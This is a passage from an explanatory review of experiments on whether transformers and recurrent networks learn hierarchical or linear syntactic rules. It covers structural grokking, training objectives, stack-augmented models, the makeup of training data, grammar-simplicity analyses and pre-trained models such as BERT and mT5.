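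The third task was to make a sentence negative. In training, every sentence to be negated began with its main clause, as in "The bird will sing because the cat will swim", so putting "not" before the first verb gave the same result as putting it before the main verb. The test sentences began with the subordinate clause. A correct answer would be "Because the cat will swim the bird will not sing", but all the networks overwhelmingly put "not" in the subordinate clause. In the fourth task, working out whom "himself" refers to, transformers and GRUs nearly always chose the nearest noun. LSTMs without attention gave the hierarchical answer more often, with a median of 65.8%.

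The transformers outperformed all the other networks on the in-distribution tests, so their linear answers did not come from a failure to learn the tasks. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed on grammar benchmarks mainly because of huge training sets, not because the architecture is biased towards syntax.

### Structural grokking

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argued that the earlier experiments had ended too soon. Petty and Frank had used early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on held-out sentences stops improving. This normally helps avoid overfitting and wasted computation. But the held-out sentences were ambiguous, so a network that had learned the linear rule would already get them all right, and its accuracy would not change if it later switched rules.

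Murty and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers, single networks that process input and output as one string and predict each next word. The networks had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers, with ten random seeds for each depth. Training lasted 300,000 steps of eight examples each, or 24 passes through the training data. On question formation, the training loss (the error that training reduces) was flat after about 10,000 steps.

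Generalisation kept improving long after that. When early stopping would have ended training, average accuracy at the best depth was below 40% on question formation and below 50% on tense reinflection. By the end of training, it was about 90% and 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. Murty and colleagues call this late shift structural grokking. "Grokking" already referred to a similar delay on small algorithmic tasks, where networks fit their training examples early but do well on new ones only much later. Murty and colleagues also saw a late improvement on a third task, predicting the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets.

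Nothing in the training data favours one rule at this stage, because both still fit every example. Ahuja and colleagues, who saw the same delay, say it remains unclear why the hierarchical rule comes so late. (They also found that a part of the network following the linear rule can survive the shift.)

Depth made a large difference. Murty and colleagues found that most of the ten runs at each intermediate depth passed 80% generalisation accuracy at some point, while few or none did at the shallowest and deepest settings. The shallow and deep networks reached about the same training loss as the others, so they had not simply been trained badly. The effect of depth could help explain the earlier failures, since those studies used transformers with one to three layers or with twelve.

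This result looks stronger than it is for two reasons. The averages of 80% and 90% are for the best depth, which one can identify only from the disambiguating test. The comparison of depths also counts a run as a success once its accuracy passes 80%, even if it later falls back below that level.

### Measuring how tree-like a transformer is

Murty and colleagues then looked for something inside the networks that would predict which depths succeed. Their best candidate measures how closely a transformer's computation resembles that of a tree-structured network. In a network like the Tree-GRU's encoder, the vector for "my yak" depends only on those two words. In a transformer, attention can mix in information from the rest of the sentence. The measure therefore compares each phrase's vector inside the sentence with a vector for the same phrase without its context. For a sentence S and a candidate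 tree T, the total difference is:

SCI(S, T) = Σ d(v_p^S, ṽ_p), summed over all phrases p in T

Here v_p^S is the vector for phrase p within S, ṽ_p is the vector for p on its own, and d is a distance between vectors. SCI stands for span contextual invariance, although a lower value means that context matters less. The method searches for the tree T̂ that best approximates the transformer's computation, and compares it with the average over trees:

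t_score = average over sentences of [E_T SCI(S, T) − SCI(S, T̂)]

E_T is the average over possible trees. The score is high when the network treats the phrases of one tree as much more self-contained than those of a typical tree.

The score rose during training at every depth analysed and was highest at the depth that generalised best. Two other candidate measures, weight size and how narrowly attention focuses, also rose during training but did not predict which depth generalised best. Shallow networks had the largest weights and the most focused attention but never generalised hierarchically.

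In all the networks, including those that failed the generalisation test, the best-fitting trees moved closer to the correct syntax as training went on. This resembles Berwick and colleagues' objection to the Bayesian learner, that a learner can acquire the phrase structure of a sentence without using it in the rule for questions. The computation followed a tree more strongly at the successful depth than at the others. This is a correlation across only a few depths, and it does not establish that becoming more tree-like causes the change of rule.

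### What the network learns to predict

Murty and colleagues had changed the training objective as well as the length of training. Their networks predicted every word in the string, including the input, whereas the earlier encoder-decoder networks predicted only the output. Ahuja and colleagues tested the effect of this difference directly.

Take the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question. Counting the punctuation and the marker that asks for a question, the pair makes a string of 21 tokens, s₁ to s₂₁. The input is the first 11 and the output is the last 10. The language-modelling loss is:

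L_LM = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21

Each term is small when the network gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The sequence-to-sequence loss, which McCoy and colleagues and Petty and Frank had used, has the same form but fewer terms:

L_seq2seq = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 12 to 21

The missing terms, 1 to 11, are for predicting the statement itself. A sequence-to-sequence network takes "my walrus does move" as input but never has to predict "does" from "my walrus".

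Ahuja and colleagues compared these two objectives with three others on five tasks: question formation in English, question formation in German, tense reinflection, passivisation (turning an active sentence into a passive one) and simple agreement, in which the network reads the start of a present-tense sentence and predicts the verb. They left out two combinations of objective and task because the objective did not suit the task. For each of the others, they trained five copies of the network, for 300,000 steps on most tasks.

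| Objective | What the network predicts | Tasks with strong hierarchical generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every token of the input and output | All five |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The output, after a separate encoder reads the input | Tense reinflection |
| Prefix language modelling | The output, using a single decoder | Passivisation |
| Classification | One label, such as the auxiliary to put first | None |
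| Cloze completion | Auxiliaries or verbs hidden from the sentence | None |

Copies trained with language modelling averaged about 75% on English question formation and on tense reinflection, and roughly 100% on German questions and passivisation. On the two tasks with the 75% average, the copies varied widely, with some reaching 100% and others falling well short. Apart from the two exceptions in the table, no copy trained with another objective reached 100% in this comparison.

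The success of sequence-to-sequence training on tense reinflection may not show that the network learned the syntactic rule. In that dataset the first noun is always the main verb's subject, so the first-noun rule would also score 100%. Ahuja and colleagues found that the tree-likeness score rose during training in the language model but stayed low in the sequence-to-sequence network. They also trained simple classifiers to read each word's grammatical category from the networks' final layers. The classifiers were 99% accurate for the language model and 50% accurate for the sequence-to-sequence network. Both findings suggest that the sequence-to-sequence network used a shortcut, though neither directly shows which rule it used.

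Prefix language modelling gives the cleanest comparison with language modelling, because it can use the same single decoder and differ only in leaving the input terms out of the loss. It did worse than language modelling on English questions at the standard six layers. With twelve layers it averaged 60%, and three of the five copies generalised perfectly. On German questions and passivisation, it matched language modelling at some depths. Predicting the input therefore makes a model more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but isn't necessary. Changing the number of layers, the number of attention heads or the vector size never brought sequence-to-sequence training, classification or cloze completion up to the level of language modelling on English question formation.

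Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the linear rule is simpler only if the task is just to choose an auxiliary. A network that must predict whole sentences has to account for all the dependencies between their words, and a single hierarchical description may do this more simply than a separate linear rule for each dependency. For example, to predict "do" in the copied statement "my zebras by the yak do read", a language model has to make it agree with "zebras", while a sequence-to-sequence network can copy "do" from the input. Predicting this agreement cannot be the whole explanation, since the past-tense inputs in tense reinflection contain none. The choice of training sentences also matters, and Qin and colleagues put more weight on it than on the architecture or the objective.

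### Do transformers have a linear bias?

Petty and Frank's results still hold for the networks they trained but do not show that transformers in general prefer linear rules. On English questions and tense reinflection, the high averages came from combining the language-modelling objective with long training. Early stopping was not the only reason for the linear answers, because the sequence-to-sequence transformers that Ahuja and colleagues trained for the full 300,000 steps still failed on English questions. The language-modelling objective was not enough by itself either, since Murty's networks had it and still scored below 50% at the point of early stopping.

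It would be equally wrong to say that transformers have a built-in hierarchical bias, because some copies of the same network fail and the successes may have little to do with the transformer design. Ahuja and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs on question formation. Those trained with the language-modelling loss generalised hierarchically, and those trained with the sequence-to-sequence loss did not. This supports the idea that the training objective is a source of the bias, but it covers only one task. McCoy's GRU with location-based attention also did well on question formation but scored 0.00 on tense reinflection.

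Some evidence suggests that the GRU result does not extend to agreement. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained simple recurrent networks as language models on a version of tense reinflection in which every verb has the auxiliary "do". On the generalisation test, the networks gave the linear answer 92% of the time and the hierarchical answer 4% of the time. However, these networks were not GRUs, and they got only about half of the in-distribution sentences fully right.

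### Building structure into a transformer

DuSell and Cotterell mainly asked whether a transformer with some built-in support for syntax would learn the hierarchical rule without correct trees, pre-training or very long training. They added a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first to come out. Stacks are useful for analysing nested phrases. In "The salamanders who do sleep don't amuse my newt", for example, a program can put the unfinished main clause on the stack when it reaches "who", analyse the relative clause, and then return to the main clause.

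An ordinary stack requires a definite choice at each word: add an item, remove one or do nothing. Networks learn through small adjustments, so DuSell and Cotterell used two kinds of stack that allow partial choices. A superposition stack computes the result of all three actions and blends them according to their probabilities. A nondeterministic stack keeps track of all possible sequences of actions, with a weight for each, so the network doesn't have to commit to one analysis of a sentence before reading the rest. Either kind replaces ordinary attention in one or two of the transformer's five layers, and the network learns which actions to take without being given the correct ones.

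DuSell and Cotterell trained five small networks of each type, with about 200,000 weights each, as language models. They stopped training when performance on ambiguous held-out data no longer improved. They measured the average probability each network gave to the answer each rule predicts, rather than looking only at the network's most probable answer. The last column below is for the version of tense reinflection with "do".

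| Transformer | Whole question, MOVE-MAIN | Whole question, MOVE-FIRST | First word, MOVE-MAIN | Main verb, hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% | 14.5% |
| One superposition stack | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% | 37.0% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16.1% | 22.2% | 69.7% | 12.8% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% | 47.6% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% | 16.7% |

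The gain is clearest for whole questions, where the network with one nondeterministic stack gave the hierarchical question an average probability of 32%, compared with less than 1% for the plain transformer. Results for the first word alone can be misleading. The plain transformer usually gave the right auxiliary a higher probability at the start, but for whole questions it gave the MOVE-FIRST version a higher probability.

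The gain on agreement is weaker. Even the best network slightly preferred the linear rule on the version with "do". On McCoy's original version, the network with one nondeterministic stack scored 6%, no better than the plain transformer's 9%. Results also varied widely between copies, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points around the 32%. DuSell and Cotterell describe the stack networks as generalising in a human-like way, but that description fits question formation much better than agreement. By McCoy's two-task standard, the networks do not have a general hierarchical bias.

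Another approach changes attention itself. In a Tree Transformer, words in the lower layers can attend mainly to words in the same phrase, and the phrases grow from layer to layer until they cover the whole sentence. The network learns for itself where the phrases begin and end. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, trained such networks to detect agreement errors, using 2,400 sentences for which the nearest-noun rule and the subject rule gave the same verdict. On sentences where the rules disagreed, the Tree Transformer had an F1 score of 66.1, and an otherwise similar transformer without the tree mechanism had 67.4. (F1 combines how many errors a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct, on a scale up to 100.)

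Ginn also pre-trained a Tree Transformer on English text and examined the phrases it formed. It usually joined "the" to a following adjective before joining the adjective to its noun, and it rarely treated a relative clause as a unit. McCoy had already shown, using right-branching trees, that the wrong tree gives no advantage. The agreement test is less informative about tree-based attention in general, because its networks were trained to classify sentences, and Ahuja's ordinary transformers also failed to generalise hierarchically when trained on classification.

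In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) compared three other designs that work out sentence structure without being given correct trees. They trained each on about 100 million tokens of English and tested it on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical version a higher probability. A standard transformer scored highest overall at 76.3%, while the three structured models scored 73.5%, 72.4% and 69.8%. One of the three, GPST, which builds a tree as it generates a sentence, was slightly better than the transformer on subject-verb agreement, with 87.6% against 85.6%. Ordinary English contains examples that distinguish the two rules, so these scores reflect what the models learned from those examples as well as any preference they started with.

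GPST had a clearer advantage on artificial languages made of nested brackets. It was the best at telling correct strings from incorrect ones when they were longer than those in training, and its accuracy fell least when the mismatched brackets were far apart. But when Arps and colleagues retrained GPST and the other two designs on the same English text with different random seeds, each design produced noticeably different trees from one run to the next.

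## How does the training data decide which rule wins?

The experiments so far mostly kept the training sentences fixed and changed the network, its objective or the length of training. Qin and colleagues varied the sentences instead. They trained transformers as language models for 300,000 steps, the setup in which Ahuja and colleagues' five copies had averaged about 75% on English questions. They used 50 random seeds for each set of training data, enough to show how often each outcome occurs. The rule the networks learned depended largely on the share of centre-embedded sentences, and how consistently they applied it depended on how many different sentence structures the data contained.

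### Centre-embedded sentences

Half of the standard question-formation data consists of statements to copy. These examples can affect which question rule a network learns, even though copying doesn't involve choosing an auxiliary to move. Qin and colleagues kept all the questions and combined them with no copying examples, only right-branching ones, or only centre-embedded ones. All the networks reached 100% in-distribution accuracy. Without centre-embedded copying examples, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it.

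The likely reason is that centre embedding makes the next word hard to predict from nearby words. In "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", each auxiliary comes one or two words after its subject. In "My walrus that the dogs do comfort does move", the word before "does" is "comfort", and the nearest noun is "dogs", which would call for "do". Looking back a fixed number of words doesn't help, because relative clauses vary in length. The network also has to keep track of two subjects, "dogs" for the verb in the clause and "walrus" for the main verb. Grouping "my walrus that the dogs do comfort" into one phrase solves both problems, and a network that does this when copying already has most of what MOVE-MAIN requires.

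Sentences like this one are also direct evidence that verbs agree with their subjects, which might be the real cause of the effect. The tense experiments suggest otherwise. There, Qin and colleagues could put centre-embedded sentences into the task itself without giving the rule away, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", where both nouns are plural and both rules give "are". They varied the share of such sentences from 5% to 95%. In the rest, a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinets are here". (They call these right-branching, although the phrase does come between subject and verb.)

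With 5% centre-embedded sentences in the training data, most networks scored below 50% on test sentences with a prepositional phrase and around 50% on those with a relative clause. At 50%, most networks succeeded on both. Every training sentence still fitted both rules, so centre embedding can favour the hierarchical rule without contradicting the linear one.

One result doesn't fit the explanation as well. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet", the keys are the subject of both "unlock" and the main verb that follows, while "The keys that the bear uses" has a second subject, the bear, nested inside the phrase. The second kind should make a tree more useful, but in a further experiment with 30 seeds, both kinds worked equally well for questions, and the first kind worked better for tense.

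### Small changes in the mixture

Qin and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of copying example in different proportions. Adding 1% right-branching statements to an otherwise centre-embedded set sharply reduced median generalisation accuracy. With 99% right-branching statements, the networks consistently scored 0%, which means they had learned the linear rule.

Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded statements raised the score to about 25%. Guessing among the four auxiliaries in the data ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't") would give the same score, so these networks had learned neither MOVE-FIRST nor the syntactic rule.

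Copying examples seem to help partly by making the test sentences familiar, but the jump from 25% to 0% also suggests that this isn't all they do. Ahuja and colleagues had found that removing all the copying examples greatly lowered accuracy on questions but hardly affected tense reinflection. They suspected unfamiliarity, because only the question test contains a kind of sentence that would then be entirely new. But 500 centre-embedded statements among 50,000 were enough for the networks to apply a rule to such sentences, and that rule was linear. The networks needed a larger share to apply the hierarchical rule.

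In the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, centre-embedded statements are indirect positive evidence for the question rule. Qin and colleagues take their results to support the linguist David Lightfoot, who held that a child can learn a particular rule from simple examples if the rest of the input is rich enough. They add that simple sentences alone did not produce a preference for hierarchical structure in a network with no stronger built-in bias. The preference also depends on the learner because, as DuSell and Cotterell point out, for any training set one could construct a learner that ignores any hints it contains.

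### Runs that settle and runs that swing

Networks trained on the same data often ended up with different rules, and many never settled. To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation, the average size of the change in generalisation accuracy from one test to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Acc_t is the accuracy at test t, and |T| is the number of tests, about 150 per run. A network that stays at 0% for a long time and then climbs steadily to 100% has a total variation of about 0.007, because its changes add up to 1 and the formula divides that sum by 150. A network whose accuracy moves up or down by 40 percentage points at every test has a total variation of 0.4. The measure is therefore high for repeated swings and close to zero for a single late change of rule.

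Training loss and in-distribution accuracy were steady in all the runs. On the original question data, every network had 0% generalisation accuracy when the training loss levelled off. After that, generalisation accuracy diverged between runs, and in some it was still fluctuating at the end of training, even though the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) fell throughout.

Across five mixtures of copying examples, every run with a stable score ended at either 100% or 0%. The mixture affected how many runs stabilised and which rule they settled on. Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of stable intermediate scores to competition between the rules. When a network applies one rule to all test sentences, small changes to its weights make little difference. A network with a middling score applies different rules to different sentences. The training questions don't correct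 this inconsistency because both rules answer them all correctly, so further training can keep changing which rule the network applies to which sentences.

Qin and colleagues use the same account to explain structural grokking, the late change of rule that Murty and colleagues found. They say the delay occurs when the data contains some sentences that favour the linear rule and others that favour the hierarchical one. Without this mix, a network learns one of the rules straight away. This explains how a late change is possible, but less clearly why it is usually from the linear rule to the hierarchical one.

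*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 80 seeds per condition and twice as many training steps, found the same split between runs. Average accuracy on questions jumped from near 0% to about 80% when the share of centre-embedded sentences reached 10%, but individual runs fell into two groups, one at 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copying examples were centre-embedded, some networks learned the linear rule, possibly because the sentences were not varied enough.

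Network size also mattered. When 90% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most six-layer networks reached 100% and some ended at 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule systematically.

### The number of different structures

Two sentences can use different words and still have the same syntax tree, as with "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples". Qin and colleagues define the diversity of a dataset as the number of distinct trees in it. To vary diversity separately from centre embedding, they always used 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements, and changed only the number of distinct trees among the statements. They counted a network as committed to a rule if its generalisation accuracy was above 95% or below 5%.

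| Distinct trees in the copying examples | Training | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | How to treat particular structures |
| About 5 to 20 | Unstable | No consistent rule |
| 50 or more | Stable | The hierarchical rule |

A network can have a stable score without having learned a general rule, as the networks in the first row did. To find out what they had learned, Qin and colleagues sorted the test sentences by tree-edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn a sentence's tree into one from the copying examples. Networks trained with a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that tree or a similar one, and guessed on very different ones. With five trees, accuracy no longer depended on distance, which suggests that the networks had begun to extend the rule to new structures.

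Diversity does not in itself favour the hierarchical rule. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues made 99% of the copying examples right-branching and varied the number of different trees among the remaining 1%, which were centre-embedded. The same three stages appeared, but at high diversity the networks committed to the linear rule. More varied centre-embedded sentences made the networks apply a rule more widely, but the overall mixture still determined which rule they applied.

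Ahuja and colleagues suspect that variety also explains why their networks did better on German questions than on English ones. The German sentences contain two forms of the main verb, infinitives and past participles, while the English sentences contain only one.

### Evidence from natural text and artificial languages

All these sentences come from small artificial grammars with a vocabulary of 72 items. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried something similar with English Wikipedia. They removed every sentence with a noun phrase between the subject and its verb, and sentences with deeply nested clauses. They then trained a small transformer first on one filtered corpus of 50 million tokens and then on another. For comparison, they trained other copies whose first corpus included the kinds of sentences they had removed.

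The networks chose between a correct and an incorrect verb. On an artificial test built around attractors, where guessing would give 50%, they scored 56.0% when trained without the removed sentences and 61.5% when trained with them. On a smaller test of natural sentences, the scores were 61.4% without them and 69.9% with them. The experiment supports the importance of the data but doesn't single out centre embedding, because sentences with attractors are direct evidence against the linear rule, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not separate their effect from that of deep nesting. The low scores also don't show that the networks had adopted the linear rule, since following that rule would mean always choosing the wrong verb when the nearest noun is an attractor.

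Much of the benefit depended on keeping the same vocabulary. When the second corpus was in English but used new codes for all its words and word pieces, the gain on the artificial test fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.8. What the networks had learned about agreement in the first corpus was hard to reuse without the familiar words.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reports that transformers learned English better after initial training on wordless artificial languages with hierarchical dependencies, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. Initial training on strings that repeat their first half, which have long-distance dependencies but no hierarchy, made later performance worse. These experiments measured general prediction and grammatical judgement, not which rule a model follows when two fit the same examples.

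### How a tree-based rule can be simpler

"Agree with the most recent noun" is shorter to state than the hierarchical rule, but Ahuja and colleagues suggested that a language model needs the simplest description of whole sentences. A regular grammar makes that description longer. When "my zebra by the yaks" comes before the main verb, the grammar needs rules that track that the latest noun was plural and that the verb is still to come. When the same words come at the end of a sentence, it needs rules that track that the sentence may stop. A regular grammar therefore needs separate sets of rules for noun phrases before and after the verb, while a context-free grammar needs only one set. The difference in length grows when noun phrases can contain relative clauses.

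To measure the saving, Ahuja and colleagues adapted the method that Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier had used for child-directed speech. They wrote two grammars for the simple agreement task, a context-free one following the hierarchical rule and a regular one following the linear rule. The grammars generate sentence types, which are sequences of categories, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb" for "The walrus sings".

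Each grammar generated 180 types, and 120 of these were common to both. Ahuja and colleagues used the shared types as training data because these are ambiguous between the two grammars. They also made a smaller pair of grammars without relative clauses, which generated 18 types each, 12 of them shared.

Like Perfors and colleagues, they scored each grammar by multiplying its prior probability by its likelihood, which here is the product of the probabilities that the grammar gives to the training types. The prior, P(G), multiplies the probabilities of all the choices that go into writing the grammar:

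P(G) = P(|V|) × Π_k [P(P_k) × P(θ_k) × Π_i P(R_{k,i})]

Here |V| is the number of nonterminals, the symbols that stand for phrases or intermediate stages of a sentence. P_k is the number of rules for expanding symbol k, θ_k is the set of probabilities of those rules, and R_{k,i} is what the i-th rule produces. For the number of symbols, and for the number of rules per symbol, they used a geometric distribution:

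P(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p

With p = 0.5, each additional nonterminal halves the prior probability. The larger context-free grammar has 25 nonterminals and 38 rules, and the larger regular grammar has 41 and 63. The 16 extra nonterminals alone divide the regular grammar's prior by 65,536, and the extra rules reduce it much further. The smaller two grammars are almost equal in size, with 15 nonterminals and 21 rules against 14 and 22.

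### The scores and what the transformers did

Ahuja and colleagues also scored two extreme grammars: a flat grammar, which is a memorised list of the training types, and a one-state grammar, which lets any category follow any other. The table's scores are natural logarithms, so the prior and the likelihood add up to the total, and the total closest to zero is best.

| Data and score | Context-free | Regular | Flat | One-state |
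|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 types, prior | −367 | −619 | −4567 | −58 |
| 120 types, likelihood | −639 | −616 | −574 | −2297 |
| 120 types, total | **−1006** | −1235 | −5141 | −2355 |
| 12 types, prior | −169 | −190 | −281 | −51 |
| 12 types, likelihood | −34 | −30 | −30 | −121 |
| 12 types, total | −203 | −220 | −311 | **−172** |

With 120 types, the flat grammar fits best. It gives each type a probability of 1/120, for a log-likelihood of 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. But it has to list every type, and the penalty for that length makes its total score by far the worst. The regular grammar fits the data 23 points better than the context-free grammar, but the context-free grammar gains 252 points for being shorter, so its total is 229 points higher.

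With 12 types, the context-free grammar still beats the regular one, but the one-state grammar beats both because it is short enough to make up for fitting the data badly. The penalty for a grammar's length is the same however much data it has to explain, while the penalty for a poor fit grows with every additional type. A more elaborate grammar therefore wins only when the data is varied enough.

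Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on 50,000 sentences from each dataset. With 120 types, the networks chose the verb that agrees with the subject almost 100% of the time on the generalisation test. A rule of agreeing with the first noun would score just as well, so they also checked every verb in the sentence. The first-noun rule gets all the verbs right in only 33% of the sentences, and the networks did substantially better. With 12 types, the networks scored about 50% and assigned about equal probability to sentences that follow either rule.

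The hierarchical preference therefore appeared only in the dataset where the context-free grammar won. The match is looser for the 12-type data, where that grammar lost. A one-state grammar does not favour either agreement rule, which fits the 50% score, but it also permits the words in any order. In addition, only the deeper networks scored 50%. Two-layer networks scored close to 0%, so they had learned the linear rule, and comparing grammars does not explain why depth should matter.

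### How well the explanation holds up

The totals depend on how well Ahuja and colleagues wrote the grammars. They checked this with a search that repeatedly merges two nonterminals whenever doing so improves the total. On the 120-type data, the context-free grammar improved to −984 and the regular one to −1051. The context-free grammar still scored better, but its lead shrank from 229 points to 67, so most of the original advantage came from an unnecessarily long regular grammar. The search can miss better grammars because it always takes the best merge available at that step.

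On the 12-type data, the merged context-free grammar reached −155 and overtook the one-state grammar. However, it no longer followed the hierarchical rule, because it also generated sentences that fit only the linear one. The merged grammar is therefore a better match than the one-state grammar for the deeper transformers, which preferred neither rule.

Ahuja and colleagues also had to choose a prior, and they repeated the comparison with values of p from 0.01 to 0.99 and with 49 combinations in which the value for symbols could differ from the value for rules. The context-free grammar always beat the regular one on the larger dataset and always lost to the one-state grammar on the smaller dataset. They varied how heavily length is penalised, but assumed throughout that a grammar's length is the right measure of simplicity for a transformer. DuSell and Cotterell note that simplicity is always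 relative to how a learner represents what it learns, and a rule that takes few symbols to write down may be hard to express in a network's weights.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), a similar study of other tasks, ran into this problem. It used a trade-off between fit and complexity to predict when transformers would memorise their training tasks and when they would generalise. In some conditions with few different tasks, the transformers stayed close to memorisation even though memorising fit the data almost no better than generalising. The paper concludes that memorising a few items must be much simpler for a transformer than the paper's complexity measure implied. Qin and colleagues' networks also memorised when the data had few trees, but the flat grammar, which represents memorisation, comes last in both of Ahuja and colleagues' comparisons.

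The evidence connecting the grammars to the transformers is a correlation across two datasets for one task. The datasets differ in more than the number of types, since only the larger one has relative clauses, including centre-embedded ones. Given Qin and colleagues' findings, one would expect a stronger hierarchical preference there even without comparing grammars. The regular grammar with the linear rule did not score highest on either dataset. A more demanding test would include data on which it does, to see whether transformers then learn the linear rule.

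The method also counts each sentence type once, regardless of how many sentences belong to it. A grammar would get the same score on a training set with 1% centre-embedded sentences as on one with 99%, provided that the same types occurred in both. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, these proportions determined whether networks learned the linear or the hierarchical rule. The findings do not directly contradict each other, because Qin and colleagues studied questions and tense, for which Ahuja and colleagues did not build grammars. But to cover those tasks, the explanation would have to account for frequency.

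Qin and colleagues also object that the account does not explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule after the linear one, or why networks trained on the same data end up with different rules. Ahuja and colleagues say they analyse an ideal learner, and do not claim that transformers contain or compare such grammars. An ideal learner that always chose the highest-scoring grammar would choose the same one every time it saw the same data, but on some mixtures, some of Qin and colleagues' stable runs ended at 100% and others at 0%.

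## Does pre-training on ordinary text produce a preference for syntax?

Pre-training on enough ordinary text makes a transformer more likely to learn the syntactic rule when researchers later fine-tune it on ambiguous examples. The amount needed ranges from five million words of child-directed speech in one experiment to more than a billion words of Wikipedia and books in another. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are small by current standards.

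### The method and a first result

Researchers fine-tune a pre-trained model on ambiguous examples and then give it the usual generalisation test. They can repeat the fine-tuning on the same network with random weights to separate the effect of pre-training from the effects of the network's design and the fine-tuning procedure.

Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, applied the method to BERT-Large, a Google model that learned by filling in hidden words. They fine-tuned it to sort sentences into two classes. In the question task, it learned to accept "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" and reject "Is the man who going has seen the cat?" The main auxiliary in the underlying statement is also the last one, so these examples fit both MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-LAST. In the test sentences, the relative clause came at the end, and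 MOVE-LAST would have accepted "Is the man has seen the cat who going?"

They fine-tuned 20 copies of the model per task and scored each copy by the percentage of sentence pairs in which it classified both sentences correctly. Guessing would score 25%. On the task about questions, all 20 copies scored above 99%. On a task about whom "himself" refers to, the median score was over 92%.

BERT might have solved both tasks by recognising ordinary English. A third task guarded against this, because its classes depended on whether the verb in the embedded clause was in the past tense, and both versions were good English. The median was over 99%. The fourth task concerned words like "any", which need a negative word in the right structural position, and the median was about 0%. Six of the 20 copies sorted these test sentences consistently, apparently by whether "any" came late in the sentence. In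 those sentences, "any" came late exactly when it was in the main clause, so the failure doesn't show which kind of rule they had learned.

Warstadt and Bowman estimate a 5% chance that arbitrary surface rules would match the structural answer on at least three of the four tasks. The estimate is rough because it assumes the tasks are independent and each has a one-in-four chance of a match. They also had no untrained BERT for comparison.

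### Pre-trained networks and their randomised copies

Mueller and colleagues made that comparison in *Coloring the Blank Slate*. They tested question formation and passivisation in English and German, using models that write out the transformed sentence. The models were T5 and BART, which are encoder-decoder transformers that learned to restore damaged English text, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART.

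To make a sentence passive, the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun. From "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", the hierarchical rule gives "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns", and the linear rule gives "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses."

The table shows how often each network moved the correct auxiliary or noun on the generalisation test. The scores for pre-trained models are averages over the course of fine-tuning. The scores for the randomised mT5 are the best it reached in up to 500 passes through the data.

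| Network | Questions, English | Questions, German | Passives, English | Passives, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM, from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Small transformer, from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |
| mT5 with random weights, best score | 50% | 44% | 25% | 50% |

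When the small networks missed the hierarchical answer, they nearly always used the linear rule. The randomised mT5 followed neither rule consistently, and Mueller and colleagues thought this was because it had too many weights for 100,000 training examples. The comparison shows that mT5's size and design did not produce its hierarchical answers under this fine-tuning. But pre-training isn't always necessary, since transformers trained from scratch with a language-modelling objective later learned the hierarchical rule too.

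### What the models may have read already

Pre-trained models have seen a great deal of English, perhaps including the disambiguating examples that the fine-tuning data leaves out. Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's training text for a statement next to its own question, with at least two different auxiliaries in each. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fitted MOVE-FIRST. About 0.45% of the sentences had a relative clause on the subject and an auxiliary. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of disambiguating pairs in everything mT5 read is:

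(13 / 118.3 million) × 0.0045 × 3.78 billion sentences ≈ 2

This means the models had little direct practice at the task. However, the search did not count disambiguating questions that appear without their statements, and these questions are also direct positive evidence. Mueller and colleagues accept that the models had probably already seen the sentence structures in the generalisation test. The result therefore shows what a model learns from a large sample of English, not how it would generalise if English favoured neither rule.

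One experiment suggests that the models do more than reproduce familiar-looking sentences. mT5 was fine-tuned on English passives and on copying German sentences, then tested on producing German passives. It moved the correct noun phrase to the front but kept English word order, left the German case endings unchanged, and inserted the English words "was" and "by". A model imitating German passives from its training text would not write this, which looks more like the result of a series of steps, learned from English, that operate on the subject and object wherever they are in the sentence.

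### Depth, width and the kind of text

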